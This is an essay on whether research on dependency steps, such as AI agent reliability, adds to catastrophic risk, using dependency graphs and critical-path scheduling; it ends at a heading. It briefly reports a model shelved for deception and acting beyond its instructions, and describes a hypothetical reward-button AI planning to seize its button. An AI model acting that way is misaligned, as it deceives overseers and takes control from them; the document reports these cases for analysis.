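# Whether research on a dependency path to catastrophe counts as contributing to the risk

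## What the question is and what "contributing" can mean

A dangerous technology usually depends on a large body of research. Some of that research doesn't make the technology more powerful, but without it nobody could build the technology or nobody would release it. Such work may make the technology safer to handle, easier to understand or fit to sell. People who study catastrophic risk (the risk of events that would kill hundreds of millions of people or more) disagree about whether it adds to the danger. Most of the current debate is about artificial intelligence (AI), but physicists faced the same question about nuclear fission, and biologists have faced it about mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells.

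Suppose a researcher works on the reliability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as changing code or issuing refunds. The research makes an agent behave the same way each time it gets the same task and warn when it is likely to fail, but does not enable it to do any new tasks. However, the companies that build agents will not let a powerful one act without human supervision until it is reliable, and such an agent could cause a catastrophe. Has the researcher contributed to the risk from that agent?

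A dependency path is a chain of steps, each needed for the next, that ends in a given technology. Here the path runs from training a powerful model, through making it reliable, to releasing it. Capabilities are what a technology can do, not how safe, understood or usable it is. A researcher who works only on making the model reliable is therefore working on the dependency path without working on capabilities.

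In practice, AI agents' capabilities can improve much more than their reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and deliberately made some of the agents' tools fail. Over that period the models became substantially more accurate but only slightly more reliable, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Reliability and capabilities were not fully separate, though, because newer models' stated confidence also matched their actual success rate more closely. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but is not acceptable as a system that acts alone. They suggest that organisations set minimum reliability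 scores before they move an agent from a trial into real use, which is the kind of condition the example assumes.

Whether companies actually wait is less certain. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it did poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model was too deceptive and too ready to go beyond its instructions without checking back. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), OpenAI said it would keep building new versions from the same base model while it worked on these faults. Whoever fixes them is in much the same position as the researcher in the example. A safety condition can also come earlier on the path. OpenAI's *path to astra*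 describes how the company held back some large training runs until it had set higher safety and security standards for them.

But these conditions are mostly voluntary. Anthropic, a rival company, had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them. It rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If a company would release the agent whether or not it was reliable, the release never depended on reliability, and the case against the researcher changes substantially.

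### Four senses of the word

Part of the difficulty is that "contributing" can mean at least four things, and people slide between them.

The weakest sense of "contributing" is involvement, meaning the work is a step in a chain that leads to the technology. The reliability researcher is involved, but so are the engineers who trained the model and the crew who laid the cables to the data centre, so involvement alone does little to answer the question.

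Advance is how much earlier the technology arrives than it would have without the work. Suppose the company releases its agent in June 2029. If another team was about to publish an equally good method that spring, the release would have come in June anyway, and the advance is zero. It is also zero if the agent could not run before June because the data centre was unfinished. If nobody else was close and everything else was ready, the company might have had to wait until December without the work, in which case the advance is six months. The researcher's work and involvement are the same in all three cases.

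Work that advances the technology by six months does not necessarily increase the risk of catastrophe. The risk increase is the probability of catastrophe with the work minus the probability without it. Suppose that probability would have been 4% if the agent had come out in December. If governments would have used the extra months to prepare, releasing it in June might raise the probability to 4.3%. If a more careless company would have released its own agent in the autumn and taken the market, the June release might lower it to 3.8%.

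Research that doesn't bring an agent's release forward usually doesn't increase risk either, but there are exceptions. For example, making an agent more reliable without changing its release date can lower or raise the risk. The agent may have fewer accidents, but people may also trust it enough to put it in charge of a power grid.

Responsibility is the share of blame or duty that falls on the researcher for the outcome, and it can't be determined from the increase in risk alone. Suppose the work raised the probability of catastrophe from 4% to 4.3%, but the researcher developed the method for hospital scheduling software and had no reason to expect its use in a powerful agent. Few people would blame the researcher much, if at all. They would blame the executives who decided to release the agent. Theories of moral responsibility differ over how much weight to give to foresight, intention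 and the choices of others. On some of them, a person who knowingly takes part in a harmful project bears blame even if the project would have gone ahead without them.

Critics who say a researcher has "contributed to the risk" often have evidence only that the researcher was involved, while the researcher hears an accusation of responsibility. Defenders make the opposite mistake when they show that the researcher meant well and conclude that the work did not affect the risk.

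### Two starting positions

Many people start from the view that only work that raises capabilities contributes to the risk, and there are good reasons for it. A catastrophe requires a system powerful enough to cause one, and reliability work doesn't make systems more powerful. It also prevents harm directly, by preventing accidents. And if making a dangerous technology safer counted as contributing to the danger, conscientious people would have a reason to leave the field to people who care less about the danger.

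A simple picture from the AI safety discussion fits this view. A commenter on Steiner (2023), *some background for reasoning about dual use alignment*, describes it and credits it to the AI researcher Andrew Critch. There are two fuel tanks, one for capabilities and one for alignment. Many pieces of research add to both, in different ratios, and humanity loses if the capabilities tank fills first. In this picture, work that adds nothing to the capabilities tank can do no harm.

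Steiner thinks this leaves out too much. In Steiner's view, whether a piece of research is good or bad on balance depends on what other people will build with it, so it is not a property of the research itself. Someone with a plan for safe AI may do robustness research because the plan needs a system that copes with unusual inputs. Someone else can use the results to make a system competent in new areas, without caring about the rest of the plan. Steiner also calls alignment "a type of capability", since a very clever system is no use to its owner if it does not do what the owner wants. A narrower definition of capabilities avoids that confusion over words, but it does not explain why a condition of building the system should count and a condition of releasing it should not, when the catastrophe may depend on both.

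The opposite view is that research contributes to the risk if it supplies anything the catastrophe requires. If the company will not release its agent until the agent is reliable, then the outcome depends on reliability as much as on the agent's power, even though reliability sounds harmless. Another argument for this view is that everyone involved in a large project can say that somebody else did the dangerous part, and if all of them are right, then nobody contributed to something they brought about together.

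Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, comes close to this view in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He argues that people who work on alignment make artificial superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at almost any mental task) "far more tractable" as a commercial product, and so speed up the arrival of catastrophic capabilities. He thinks the danger lies in the power that such systems confer, whether or not people keep control of them. This is a stronger claim than saying that alignment is a necessary step. It says that alignment work both brings these capabilities sooner and increases the risk, and each of those claims needs its own evidence.

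If contributing to the risk meant only taking a step that the catastrophe depends on, too many people would count as contributors. The agent also needs electricity, and its builders needed somebody to teach them mathematics at school. A person who takes a necessary step may also change nothing, because ten other people may have been ready to take it the following week.

Distinguishing the senses of "contributing" resolves some of this disagreement. Those who count anything the catastrophe depends on are right that the reliability researcher is involved. Those who count only capabilities research are mostly guessing that work like this doesn't increase risk, and they may be right about that too. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the release would have waited for this work and whether getting the agent sooner leaves the world worse off, which are both questions of fact.

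### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) proposed differential technological development, which he defined as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. His premise is that it is probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in which order. In biology, for example, the proposal means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

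According to *Differential progress*, an entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively), the proposal was an alternative to slowing down all technology. The entry also notes that Bostrom later widened "technology" to include methods, techniques and ideas. In that wide sense, a method for making agents reliable is a technology, and somebody has to decide whether it is beneficial or dangerous. Taken alone it looks beneficial, but it is also part of the powerful agent, which may be dangerous. The definition doesn't specify how to classify a step that belongs to both kinds.

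A year before the essay on superintelligence, Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, raised a more general doubt about whether technologies can be reliably classed as defensive or offensive. A shield against nuclear missiles seems purely defensive, but when Ronald Reagan proposed one for the United States, many analysts objected that it would upset the balance in which neither side dared to attack. A country that no longer feared retaliation would be more able to strike first, and the Soviet Union might do something rash in anticipation. People also disagree about brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine. Some tell Nielsen that these are obviously defensive because they could help humans keep up with future AI. Others find them obviously offensive, and Nielsen notes that companies or governments could use them to influence or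 dominate people.

Nielsen's most telling example comes from Bostrom's own paper, which counts superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting". Bostrom argued in 2002 that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that getting it early would help with other dangers. In particular, it would speed up nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and so shorten the period between the first self-replicating machines and an adequate defence against them. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, and suspects that few people today would call it protective. Nielsen tentatively suggests that people worried publicly about nanotechnology in 2002 and now worry about AI, and that they classify technologies according to whichever fear is most prominent. Yet Nielsen also finds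 it at least plausible that superintelligence will be essential for developing protective technologies.

This is a strong objection to any fixed list of safe and dangerous technologies, but a weaker one to a judgement about one piece of work at one time. Nielsen grants that the answer is often reasonably clear for current technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, and recommends that independent and varied judges regularly re-evaluate the rest. The reliability researcher is one of the harder cases, because the effect of the work depends on an agent that nobody has released yet and on what other people do in the meantime.

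Someone judging such work should therefore first ask what the technology needs and whether it really needs this work, and leave the label "contributing" until later. The next step is to estimate how much sooner the technology will arrive because of the work, taking other people's efforts into account. The judge can then ask whether an earlier arrival raises the probability of catastrophe, and add any other effects of the work, such as fewer accidents or misplaced trust. Only then can the judge assess responsibility, which depends partly on how much difference the work made and partly on what the researcher knew and intended. The last step is to decide whether to stop, to delay or restrict publication, or to carry on.

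## Drawing the dependency graph

A dependency graph shows the steps that lead to a technology, with an arrow from each step to whatever needs it. Anyone who draws one has to say exactly what the technology would lack without the disputed work. People who accuse research of contributing to a risk often leave this vague.

### End point, steps and routes

Drawing the graph starts with choosing an end point, which determines what work appears on it. If the end point is the training of a model powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, the reliability researcher's work is not on the graph, because a company can train such a model without making it reliable. If the end point is the day a company lets the model act without human supervision, the work is on the graph, provided that the company would have waited for the model to become reliable. So two people can agree on every fact about reliability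 research and still disagree about whether it lies on the path, because they have chosen different end points. It helps to pick an event that an outsider could recognise. "Superintelligence" is a poor end point, because people who can't agree on whether it has arrived won't agree on what it requires.

The judge works backwards from the end point, asking what people would still lack just before the event and what each of those things requires, until only things that already exist are left. To test an arrow, the judge can imagine that everything is in place except the required step. If people could go ahead anyway, the judge should remove the arrow. Steps can include things other than research, since an agent may have to wait for a licence, a data centre or a decision by the company's board.

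Some steps are joint prerequisites, all of which must be complete before the next step can happen. Others belong to alternative routes, each a set of steps that is enough on its own to reach the technology. The graph shows both with arrows, so the judge has to mark which is which. A missing joint prerequisite stops everything after it on that route, but if one alternative route is closed, the builders may take another.

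An imaginary technology, X, can be built in two ways. In the first, engineers must complete step A and then step B. They also need D, which another team can work on at the same time. Once B and D are ready, the engineers combine them in an assembly step, F, to produce X. The second way is a quite different method, E, which produces X on its own.

```
A --> B --+
          +--> F --> X
D --------+          ^
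                     |
E -------------------+
```

X requires (A and B and D and F) or E, so no single step on this graph is necessary for X. The engineers can still use E if D is blocked, or take the longer route if E is. Blocking X would require closing off E and stopping at least one of A, B, D and F. People who call D "a necessary step towards X" usually mean that it is necessary on the route they expect the engineers to take, so their claim depends on that expectation being right.

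For the AI agent, A might be building the data centre, B training the model, D finding a method for making it reliable, and F combining the model and the method into a product. E might be a new kind of model that behaves reliably from the start. The reliability researcher works on D. If E is unlikely to work any time soon, X has to wait for D as well as A, B and F. If E is going to work next year, D may not make X arrive any sooner. The arrows are the same in both cases, so they show only that D is involved. How much earlier X arrives because of D depends on how long each step takes and on who else is working on it.

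Many real dependencies are also matters of degree. The blog post *Technological progress* (Strata of the World, 2021) describes each technology as a set of prerequisites plus a cost of reaching it from existing knowledge. The cost is infinite if a prerequisite is missing. In these terms, a step that merely helps would lower the cost without being a prerequisite, and a judge might draw it as a dotted arrow. The post also describes a "key technology", the last missing prerequisite for many inventions at once. Such a step tends to attract most of the credit or blame, but if A and B are finished and D is not, D is no more necessary than they were.

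### Steiner's technology-tree game

The same step can lead to several technologies, some of them welcome. Charlie Steiner explains this with a game on a technology tree, a branching chart of inventions used in strategy games. He holds that research is good or bad only in relation to what other people will build with it.

The players start at the left of the tree and unlock technologies, moving faster on those with stronger connections to prerequisites they already have. Yellow nodes are beneficial superintelligent AIs, and red nodes are superintelligent AIs whose motivations lead to perverse results, whoever builds them. Steiner's example of a red node is an AI that learns from a reward button. While the AI is dumb, the button is a good way to get useful work out of it, but once it is smart, it plans to take control of the button. As soon as anyone unlocks a red or yellow node, the hastiest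 researchers start to build that system. The aim is for humanity to unlock a yellow node before a red one.

This would be trivial if every player had the same aim. But some players do pure research and want to unlock as many nodes as possible. Some want to be the ones who unlock a green node, which stands for a profitable technology. Others, out of "blind haste", head for the nearest superintelligence and don't mind whether it is red or yellow. Still others want beneficial AI but are hard to coordinate with.

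Steiner advises a strong player to take the shortest path that reaches a yellow node without passing too close to a red one. Closeness matters because others are still playing, and once a technology is one step short of a red node, the hasty players have only that step left to take. A weak player cannot choose the path for the whole field, so Steiner suggests that they work out where the dominant approach to AI is heading and do research that will favour yellow nodes over red ones once the field gets there.

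Steiner uses the game to define a separate sense of "dual-use", which covers any important prerequisite of both good and bad future technologies. A good technology is one that would raise the chance of winning if somebody unlocked it for free, given the state of the game and how the other players behave. People usually call nuclear technology dual-use because it can itself produce either electricity or bombs, and in debates about alignment they often apply the word to anything that improves both alignment and capabilities, as measured on the systems at hand. In Steiner's sense, D is dual-use if it leads to both X and a protective technology, however dull D is in itself. The balance then depends partly on how many other steps X and the protective technology each still need.

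Steiner notes that alignment methods with direct applications are useful to anyone who sells AI. Steiner mostly accepts the reassurance that a method clever enough to make a bad AI feasible should also be clever enough to make a good one, but warns that the method could make large systems more valuable before anyone understands how to build good ones. For robustness and other research that is only a means to alignment, Steiner worries more about unlocking entirely new capabilities than about making existing products 5% better.

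A researcher also can't assume that their own contribution is negligible. Steiner found only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at ICML 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, so one good paper was about a fiftieth of that sub-field. Most of those papers were about present-day applications. Steiner guesses that effectively about ten people work on the kind of robustness that matters for superintelligence.

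The colours may not be fixed either. One commenter pointed out that if current chips cannot run a dangerous AI, every node is arguably yellow until somebody builds better chip factories. Another replied that the chips of 2023 were already good enough and only the algorithm was missing. The two could draw the same tree and still disagree about which research to avoid.

I find the game's real weakness elsewhere.

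Unlike the game's players, real researchers mostly can't see the tree. Steiner concedes that predicting it depends on specific models of technology and society, that there are few general rules for doing so, and that some people will find other ways of planning more useful.

### From the technology to the catastrophe

Steiner's game ends soon after somebody unlocks a red node, which represents a technology. Michael Aird's causal diagrams for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risks, show how a catastrophe could follow. In the basic diagram, somebody develops hazardous information, the information spreads, and somebody uses it in the real world. This leads to a harmful event, then the collapse of civilisation, and finally an existential catastrophe, which is either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential.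 For example, bioengineering could lead to extinction if researchers worked out how to make a dangerous pathogen, others learned the method and released the pathogen, and society never recovered from the pandemic.

Aird then adds arrows that bypass steps. Military scientists might release a pathogen they developed themselves, so the information need not spread. A pathogen might also escape from a laboratory by accident, without anyone implementing the information. And some events, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth uninhabitable, would cause extinction without a separate period of collapse. Anyone who ignores these routes will overrate some precautions. Secrecy doesn't prevent laboratory accidents, and seed banks, which could help survivors restart agriculture, wouldn't help if the initial event killed everyone.

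The diagrams also show where people can intervene. People can change what research others do and publish, make laboratories safer, or restrict access to equipment. After the first harm, they can limit the damage, for example by developing treatments quickly, and they can prepare to recover from a collapse.

This matters for the reliability researcher because the same work can affect two arrows in opposite directions. It makes an accident with the agent less likely, and it also removes an obstacle to using the agent. A graph that stopped at the agent's release would show only the second effect. Aird did not design the diagrams to capture feedback, interactions between risks or actual probabilities, so they help list the effects of a piece of work but not add them up.

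### Attempts to map real dependencies

All these graphs are sketches, and it is unclear whether anyone can draw a real one. The best statistical evidence is about whole fields of technology. In *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) analyzed 9.83 million United States patents from 1836 to 2017, with over 91 million citations between them. They sorted the patents into about 650 fields and measured how much each field relied on another by the share of its citations that went to that field. Fields that cited fast-growing fields tended to grow fast too. When the researchers redirected the citations at random 1,000 times, the correlation stayed near zero.

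They explained the pattern with a model in which new knowledge in a field depends on research effort there and on the existing knowledge in the fields it draws on. In the long run, the model reduces to a simple relation:

growth of a field = contribution of its own research effort + β × average growth of the fields it cites

The average includes the field itself and gives more weight to the fields it cites more. If β were 0, other fields would have no influence. Pichler and colleagues estimated high values of β, 0.85 for growth over one year and 0.94 over ten.

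To test the model, Pichler and colleagues fitted it to data from 1947 to 2002 and forecast the number of patents in each field for each year from 2003 to 2017. They compared these with standard forecasts that used only each field's own past. The network model's error was smaller by about 20 percentage points on average, and the model did better in 63% of fields. When they also gave the model the later growth of the neighbouring fields, which no real forecaster would have, the gain rose to 28 points and the share of fields to 86%.

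This is good evidence that dependencies between fields exist and can be measured, but much weaker evidence about any particular step. Two fields may grow together because the same customers or governments pay for both, and random citations don't rule that out. Some of the links are also odd. According to the one-year estimates, five fields, including hand tools and emergency protective circuits, would gain more from extra research in some other field than from research of their own, and all five rely heavily on medical diagnosis and surgery. The model also uses a fixed list of fields, so it leaves out the emergence of breakthrough technologies.

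In *The Scientific Contribution Graph*, Jansen (2026) works at a much finer scale. Jansen used a language model to read 655,000 open-access papers, starting from computational linguistics, and to extract about nine contributions from each. The model also listed each contribution's prerequisites, about six on average, and matched them to contributions in earlier papers where it could. The resulting graph has 6 million contributions and 36 million links. Because authors often cite a paper only for background, Jansen did not simply count citations.

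Jansen also tested whether language models could identify which existing technologies a new one would require. The best model scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 means ranking every true prerequisite above everything else. Models had done little better than chance two years earlier, so this is rapid progress on the same task a judge faces, but it is still far from producing a reliable map. Also, a technology can be built on another without requiring it. Authors describe the route they took and have little reason to mention alternatives. In the running example, if the engineers reached X through F, their papers would record A, B and D, and E might not appear anywhere.

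Drawing graphs by hand raises similar problems. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, by Étienne Fortier-Dubois, describes a historical tree of over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 connections. To keep it readable, Fortier-Dubois usually shows only the first of several independent inventions, which hides the cases where someone else would have done the work anyway. Many connections are also real but weak. Sticky tape, invented in 1930, later helped scientists discover graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. A revolver inspired an early motion-picture camera, so its maker was involved in the history of cinema, but it would be strange to conclude that cinema needed the gun.

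### Where a graph misleads

The most common fault is probably a missing step. Fortier-Dubois worked on the historical tree for months, felt sure that it included all the most important technologies, and then noticed that the compass and semiconductors were missing. Those inventions are well known, whereas someone who draws the path to a future technology has to list steps that nobody has taken yet. A missing prerequisite makes the technology look closer than it is, and a missing alternative route makes the steps on the known route look more necessary than they are.

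Some unknown routes might be found in advance. Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, studied pairs of technologies that had never appeared together in a patent. They found that inventors begin to describe two technologies in similar language almost 20 years, on average, before anyone combines them. Using patents from 2006 to 2010, they trained a model to predict which pairs would be combined later. Given one pair that was later combined and one that wasn't, the model ranked the combined pair higher about 94% of the time. But only one pair in 20,000 counted as a real combination, so even the model's top 1% would contain at least 200 candidates for each real combination. A high ranking might prompt an expert to consider a route, but it would not show that the route works. *Suspense and surprise in the book of technology* (2024) distinguishes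 innovations that society is already waiting for, such as flying cars, from surprises, and a dependency graph is bound to do worse on surprises.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) ran into several of these problems in trying to assess machines that assemble materials with atomic precision. It sorts machines into six classes by how precisely they place material and how much they produce relative to their weight. The classes run from ordinary factories to machines that would process at least their own weight in material every day for no more than $1,000. The resulting chart sets out stages on the way to a powerful technology, but it is not a dependency graph because it has no arrows.

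Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology researcher, raised three objections. First, precision and output may be the wrong measures, because what a machine can make and how it affects matter are more important. Second, the early and intermediate stages of a technology are much harder to guess than its final form. Third, nanotechnology and AI may speed each other up, with better machines making better computer chips and better AI designing better machines. Shvydun and colleagues found the third objection the most serious, since such a speedup might make the intermediate stages pass too quickly to be worth classifying. They decided the chart was probably not very valuable and published it in an appendix.

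Drexler's objection about measures is the easiest to answer on a dependency graph, because the judge can label each step with what it lets people do next. The objection about intermediate stages is harder to answer, because the disputed research usually is an intermediate stage. A judge can be fairly confident that a dangerous agent would need to be reliable and still have no idea whether today's reliability methods will help build one.

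A dependency graph cannot contain a loop, because no step in the loop could come first. When technologies feed back into each other, the judge can split each one into generations, so that today's AI leads to better chips and those chips lead to the next AI. But the arrows still don't show how much feedback amplifies an early advance. The patent model suggests how large this effect could be. With β at 0.9, one extra percentage point of growth from research effort in every field would eventually raise growth everywhere by ten points, because each field's gains feed the others.

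Substitutes complicate the graph even when they replace only one step rather than a whole route. Perhaps the engineers could replace D with a cruder method, D2, that makes the agent just reliable enough to sell. The joint prerequisite would then be "D or D2", and a judge who wrote only "D" would blame its inventor too much. For every step, it helps to ask what the builders would do if they could never have it.

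The verdict can depend entirely on how coarsely the judge draws the steps. If "AI research" is one box, everyone in the field is on the path to the dangerous agent, and the box is necessary. Merging boxes can also hide alternatives. If the judge combines E and F into "a working method for making X", that box is necessary for X, although X needs neither E nor F in particular. Very small boxes have the opposite effect. If every paper has its own box, hardly any paper is necessary, since a slightly different one would have done, and the judge clears almost everyone.

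Fortier-Dubois gave a box to whatever has its own Wikipedia page, which is sensible for a history of technology. To judge a researcher, a box should instead cover about one decision, meaning something this person or team could do or leave undone, and the particular result that the next step would use. "Reliability" is too broad for one researcher, but "a way for agents to warn when they are about to fail" is about right if the company is waiting for that.

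### Von Neumann's objection

Choosing the boxes carefully helps only if the steps are separable. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, argued in *Fortune* in June 1955 that they are not (reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century*, 2018). He thought that technologies and the sciences beneath them are so intertwined that, in the long run, only ending all technological progress would hold back the harmful parts. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". His evidence was military secrecy, which in his experience kept secret science apart from open science for perhaps five years. He expected any division into useful and harmful subjects to dissolve within a decade.

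Von Neumann thought that a ban on a dangerous technology would have to last, although a lead of a few years may be enough for an army. The ban would also have to hold everywhere, since the forbidden techniques would be militarily valuable to whoever broke it. If an authority could enforce such a ban worldwide, the world would already have solved its international problems. He added that prohibition goes against the whole spirit of the industrial age. He would have preferred to abolish war. Failing that, he put his hope in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", as quoted in the extracts on the EA Forum, *Can we survive technology*.

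Readers disagree about how much this rules out. The person who posted those extracts takes von Neumann to mean that differential technological development is doomed, and disagrees with him. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reads the same passage as allowing several years of differential development, and replies that several years could be quite valuable now if transformative AI may arrive soon. The essay supports both readings, because von Neumann grants a temporary separation but denies that it is enough. Whether it is enough depends on how people use the time. A five-year delay is worth far more if they use it to develop a vaccine than if they only wait.

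Some historical evidence also counts against von Neumann's view. Strata of the World points out that two treaties have more or less kept chemical and biological weapons under control, and that societies have held back nuclear power, which the post considers safe and useful. But the post treats these cases as exceptions, and roughly guesses that over a decade or so, the inherent difficulty of each advance matters at least several times as much as anything people do to block or encourage it.

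Jansen's figures suggest how technology can be both intertwined and separable. A typical contribution has about six direct prerequisites, few enough for a person to check one by one. If each of those has six of its own, there are up to 36 prerequisites two steps back and 46,656 six steps back, though many will overlap. So von Neumann is probably right that nearly everything leads to nearly everything else in the long run. Close to the end point, however, a judge may be able to identify the few results the builders still need.

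## Estimating how far the work moves the date

A dependency graph shows which results the builders still need, but not when they will have them. Estimating how much sooner the work brings the date also requires a duration for each step. Engineers developed most of the arithmetic for this in the 1950s to schedule the construction of chemical plants.

### The critical path method

Just before Christmas 1956, the chemical company DuPont asked one of its engineers, Morgan Walker, to find a better way to schedule construction projects. Kelley, Walker and Sayer recall in *The origins of CPM* (1989) that several friends told Walker nothing could be done and that taking the job was political suicide. Walker asked for help at Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC computer, and James Kelley, a mathematician there, worked out a model. Kelley and Walker presented the result, the critical path method,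 in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959).

The planner lists the jobs in a project, notes which must come before which, and estimates how long each will take. The planner then works forwards from the start to find the earliest date each job can finish. A job can't begin until all its prerequisites are complete, so its earliest start is the latest of their earliest finishing dates. Next, the planner works backwards from the end to find the latest date each job can finish without delaying the project. The gap between these two finishing dates is the job's slack, which Kelley and Walker called "float". A job with no slack is critical, and if it runs a week late, so does the whole project. At least one unbroken chain of critical jobs, called a critical path, runs from the start of the project to the end.

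DuPont's first live test was the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, which a team of six engineers divided into 393 jobs. Only about 10% were critical. The company's ordinary schedulers had already listed the deliveries they thought critical. The team ignored the list, checked all 156 deliveries, and found seven critical ones, three of which the schedulers had missed. By hurrying only the critical jobs, DuPont could save two months for 1% more in direct costs. Kelley and Walker expected that a manager who didn't know which jobs were critical would have hurried everything, at many times the price.

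These professional schedulers misjudged which items would hold up a project, even though it was of a familiar kind. Someone who feels sure that a piece of research is holding up a technology, or that it isn't, should therefore probably be less sure. Research differs from construction, though, and there is no reason to expect a tenth of the steps towards a dangerous AI agent to be critical.

### The running example in years

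The original method covers only joint prerequisites, because every task on a construction diagram has to be done. A dependency graph for a technology also has alternative routes. Möhring, Skutella and Stork (1999) study schedules that contain both in *Forcing Relations for AND/OR Precedence Constraints*. In such a schedule, a step that needs all of its prerequisites can start once the last of them is finished, while a step that needs only one can start once the first is finished.

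In the running example, suppose that the data centre (A) takes 6 years, training the model (B) takes 4, the reliability method (D) takes 7, and combining the model with the method (F) takes 2. The new kind of model that is reliable from the start (E) takes 15. The numbers are invented. Everyone starts as soon as they can, and X arrives in year 12:

```
B ready:    6 + 4           = 10
D ready:                       7
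F ready:    max(10, 7) + 2  = 12
E ready:                      15
X arrives:  min(12, 15)     = 12
```

Within a route, the longest required chain sets the date. On this graph, the shortest chain that uses the reliability method runs through D and F and takes nine years, but X can't be ready by then because F also needs the trained model, which isn't ready until year 10. The "shortest path" to a technology is therefore the complete route that takes the least time. Here, one complete route takes 12 years and the other takes 15.

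D is ready in year 7 and nobody can use it until year 10, so it has three years of slack. Speeding up different steps has very different effects:

| Change | X arrives in year | Advance in years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – |
| D takes 2 years less | 12 | 0 |
| A takes 2 years less | 10 | 2 |
| A takes 5 years less | 9 | 3 |
| A takes 5 years less and D takes 2 years less | 7 | 5 |

Cutting two years from D doesn't move X, because the finished method just sits unused for longer until there is a model to use it on. Cutting two years from A brings X forward by two years. But cutting five years from A brings X forward by only three, because the trained model is then ready in year 5 and D isn't finished until year 7. After that cut, D is critical, so cutting two years from it brings X forward by another two.

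Kelley noticed the same thing in construction. As planners shorten one critical job, others become critical too, and it gets harder to choose which to hurry next. How far the reliability researcher's work advances the date therefore depends on what the people building data centres do. Work that has slack today can matter a great deal if someone else's breakthrough removes it, and the researcher may not be able to foresee that.

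It also means that a judge can't simply add up how far each person's work moves the date. Alone, the faster data centre moves it by three years and the faster reliability method doesn't move it, but together they move it by five. The reliability method therefore gets no credit if the judge counts it first, and two years if the judge counts it last. I don't think either order is right in general. A judge should instead say what the others are likely to do, and measure the work against that.

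The answer also depends on what would have happened without the work. Finishing D two years sooner makes no difference to when X arrives, but if nobody ever finished D, the builders would have to wait for E, and X would arrive in year 15. A critic who compares a world with D to a world without it can therefore be right that D brought X forward by three years, and a defender who compares an earlier D to a later one can be right that the researcher's two-year speedup changed nothing. The defender's comparison is more accurate for most individual researchers, since a field usually continues when one person leaves it.

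### When slack misleads

Kelley and Walker assumed that each job would be complete before the next one began, but research is often useful before it is finished. A half-working reliability method might let the engineers begin designing the final product in year 5. D and F would then overlap, and X could arrive sooner than calculated above.

Jobs can also compete for the same people. On one project, the schedule required 27 mechanics but only eight were available, which lengthened the critical path by about 20%. Similarly, if the engineers who work on reliability at an AI company also train the model, finishing D early frees them to work on B, and X may arrive sooner even though D had slack. The shared resource could also be computing power. But a company that moves its best engineers from training to reliability may delay X.

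In the critical path method, each job has a normal duration and a shorter "crash" duration that costs more. A company waiting for a reliability method will presumably pay to get one faster, so if D would have been critical, an outside researcher who supplies it early may save the company mostly money, and less time than the diagram suggests. The effect is smaller when more spending wouldn't speed up the work, for instance because nobody has a promising idea.

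### Uncertain durations

DuPont's engineers could estimate how long it takes to pour a foundation, but nobody can reliably estimate how long it will take to develop a method that doesn't exist yet. Kelley and Walker wanted to extend their method to applied research but ran into difficulties they called "partly philosophical and partly mathematical". One was that they had no good measure of how critical a job is when its duration is uncertain. Someone judging one piece of research doesn't need such a measure and can work out the date in each scenario and average the dates.

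Suppose D takes 7 years with probability 0.7 and 13 years with probability 0.3. In the fast case X arrives in year 12, as before. In the slow case D is ready in year 13, long after the trained model, and X arrives in year 15. The average arrival year is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 15 = 12.9.

If the researcher takes two years off D, nothing changes in the fast case, but in the slow case X arrives in year 13 instead of 15. The average advance is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 years. Taking two years off A brings X forward by two years in the fast case, when everyone is waiting for the trained model, and has no effect in the slow case, so the average advance is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 years.

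A judge who replaced D's uncertain duration with its average of 8.8 years would wrongly conclude that speeding D up is pointless, because 8.8 is less than 10 and D would seem to have slack. This mistake is easy to make because most people start with a best guess for each step. When several things must all be ready, one late step delays the whole plan even if others finish early, so a plan built from average durations tends to be too optimistic.

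With alternative routes the error goes in the opposite direction, because only one route has to finish early. Suppose D reliably takes 7 years, but E is equally likely to take 9 years or 21. E's average is still 15, but X now arrives in year 9 half the time and year 12 otherwise, or 10.5 on average. Half the time, then, the work on A, B, D and F does not affect the date, and taking two years off A brings X forward by an average of one year instead of two.

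In practice there are more than two possible cases, and the probabilities are guesses. Still, the exercise changes the question from whether D "is on the critical path" to how likely it is to be there. In the 70/30 example, a critic and a defender who both accept that D has a 30% chance of being on the path have little left to disagree about on this point.

### What others would have done

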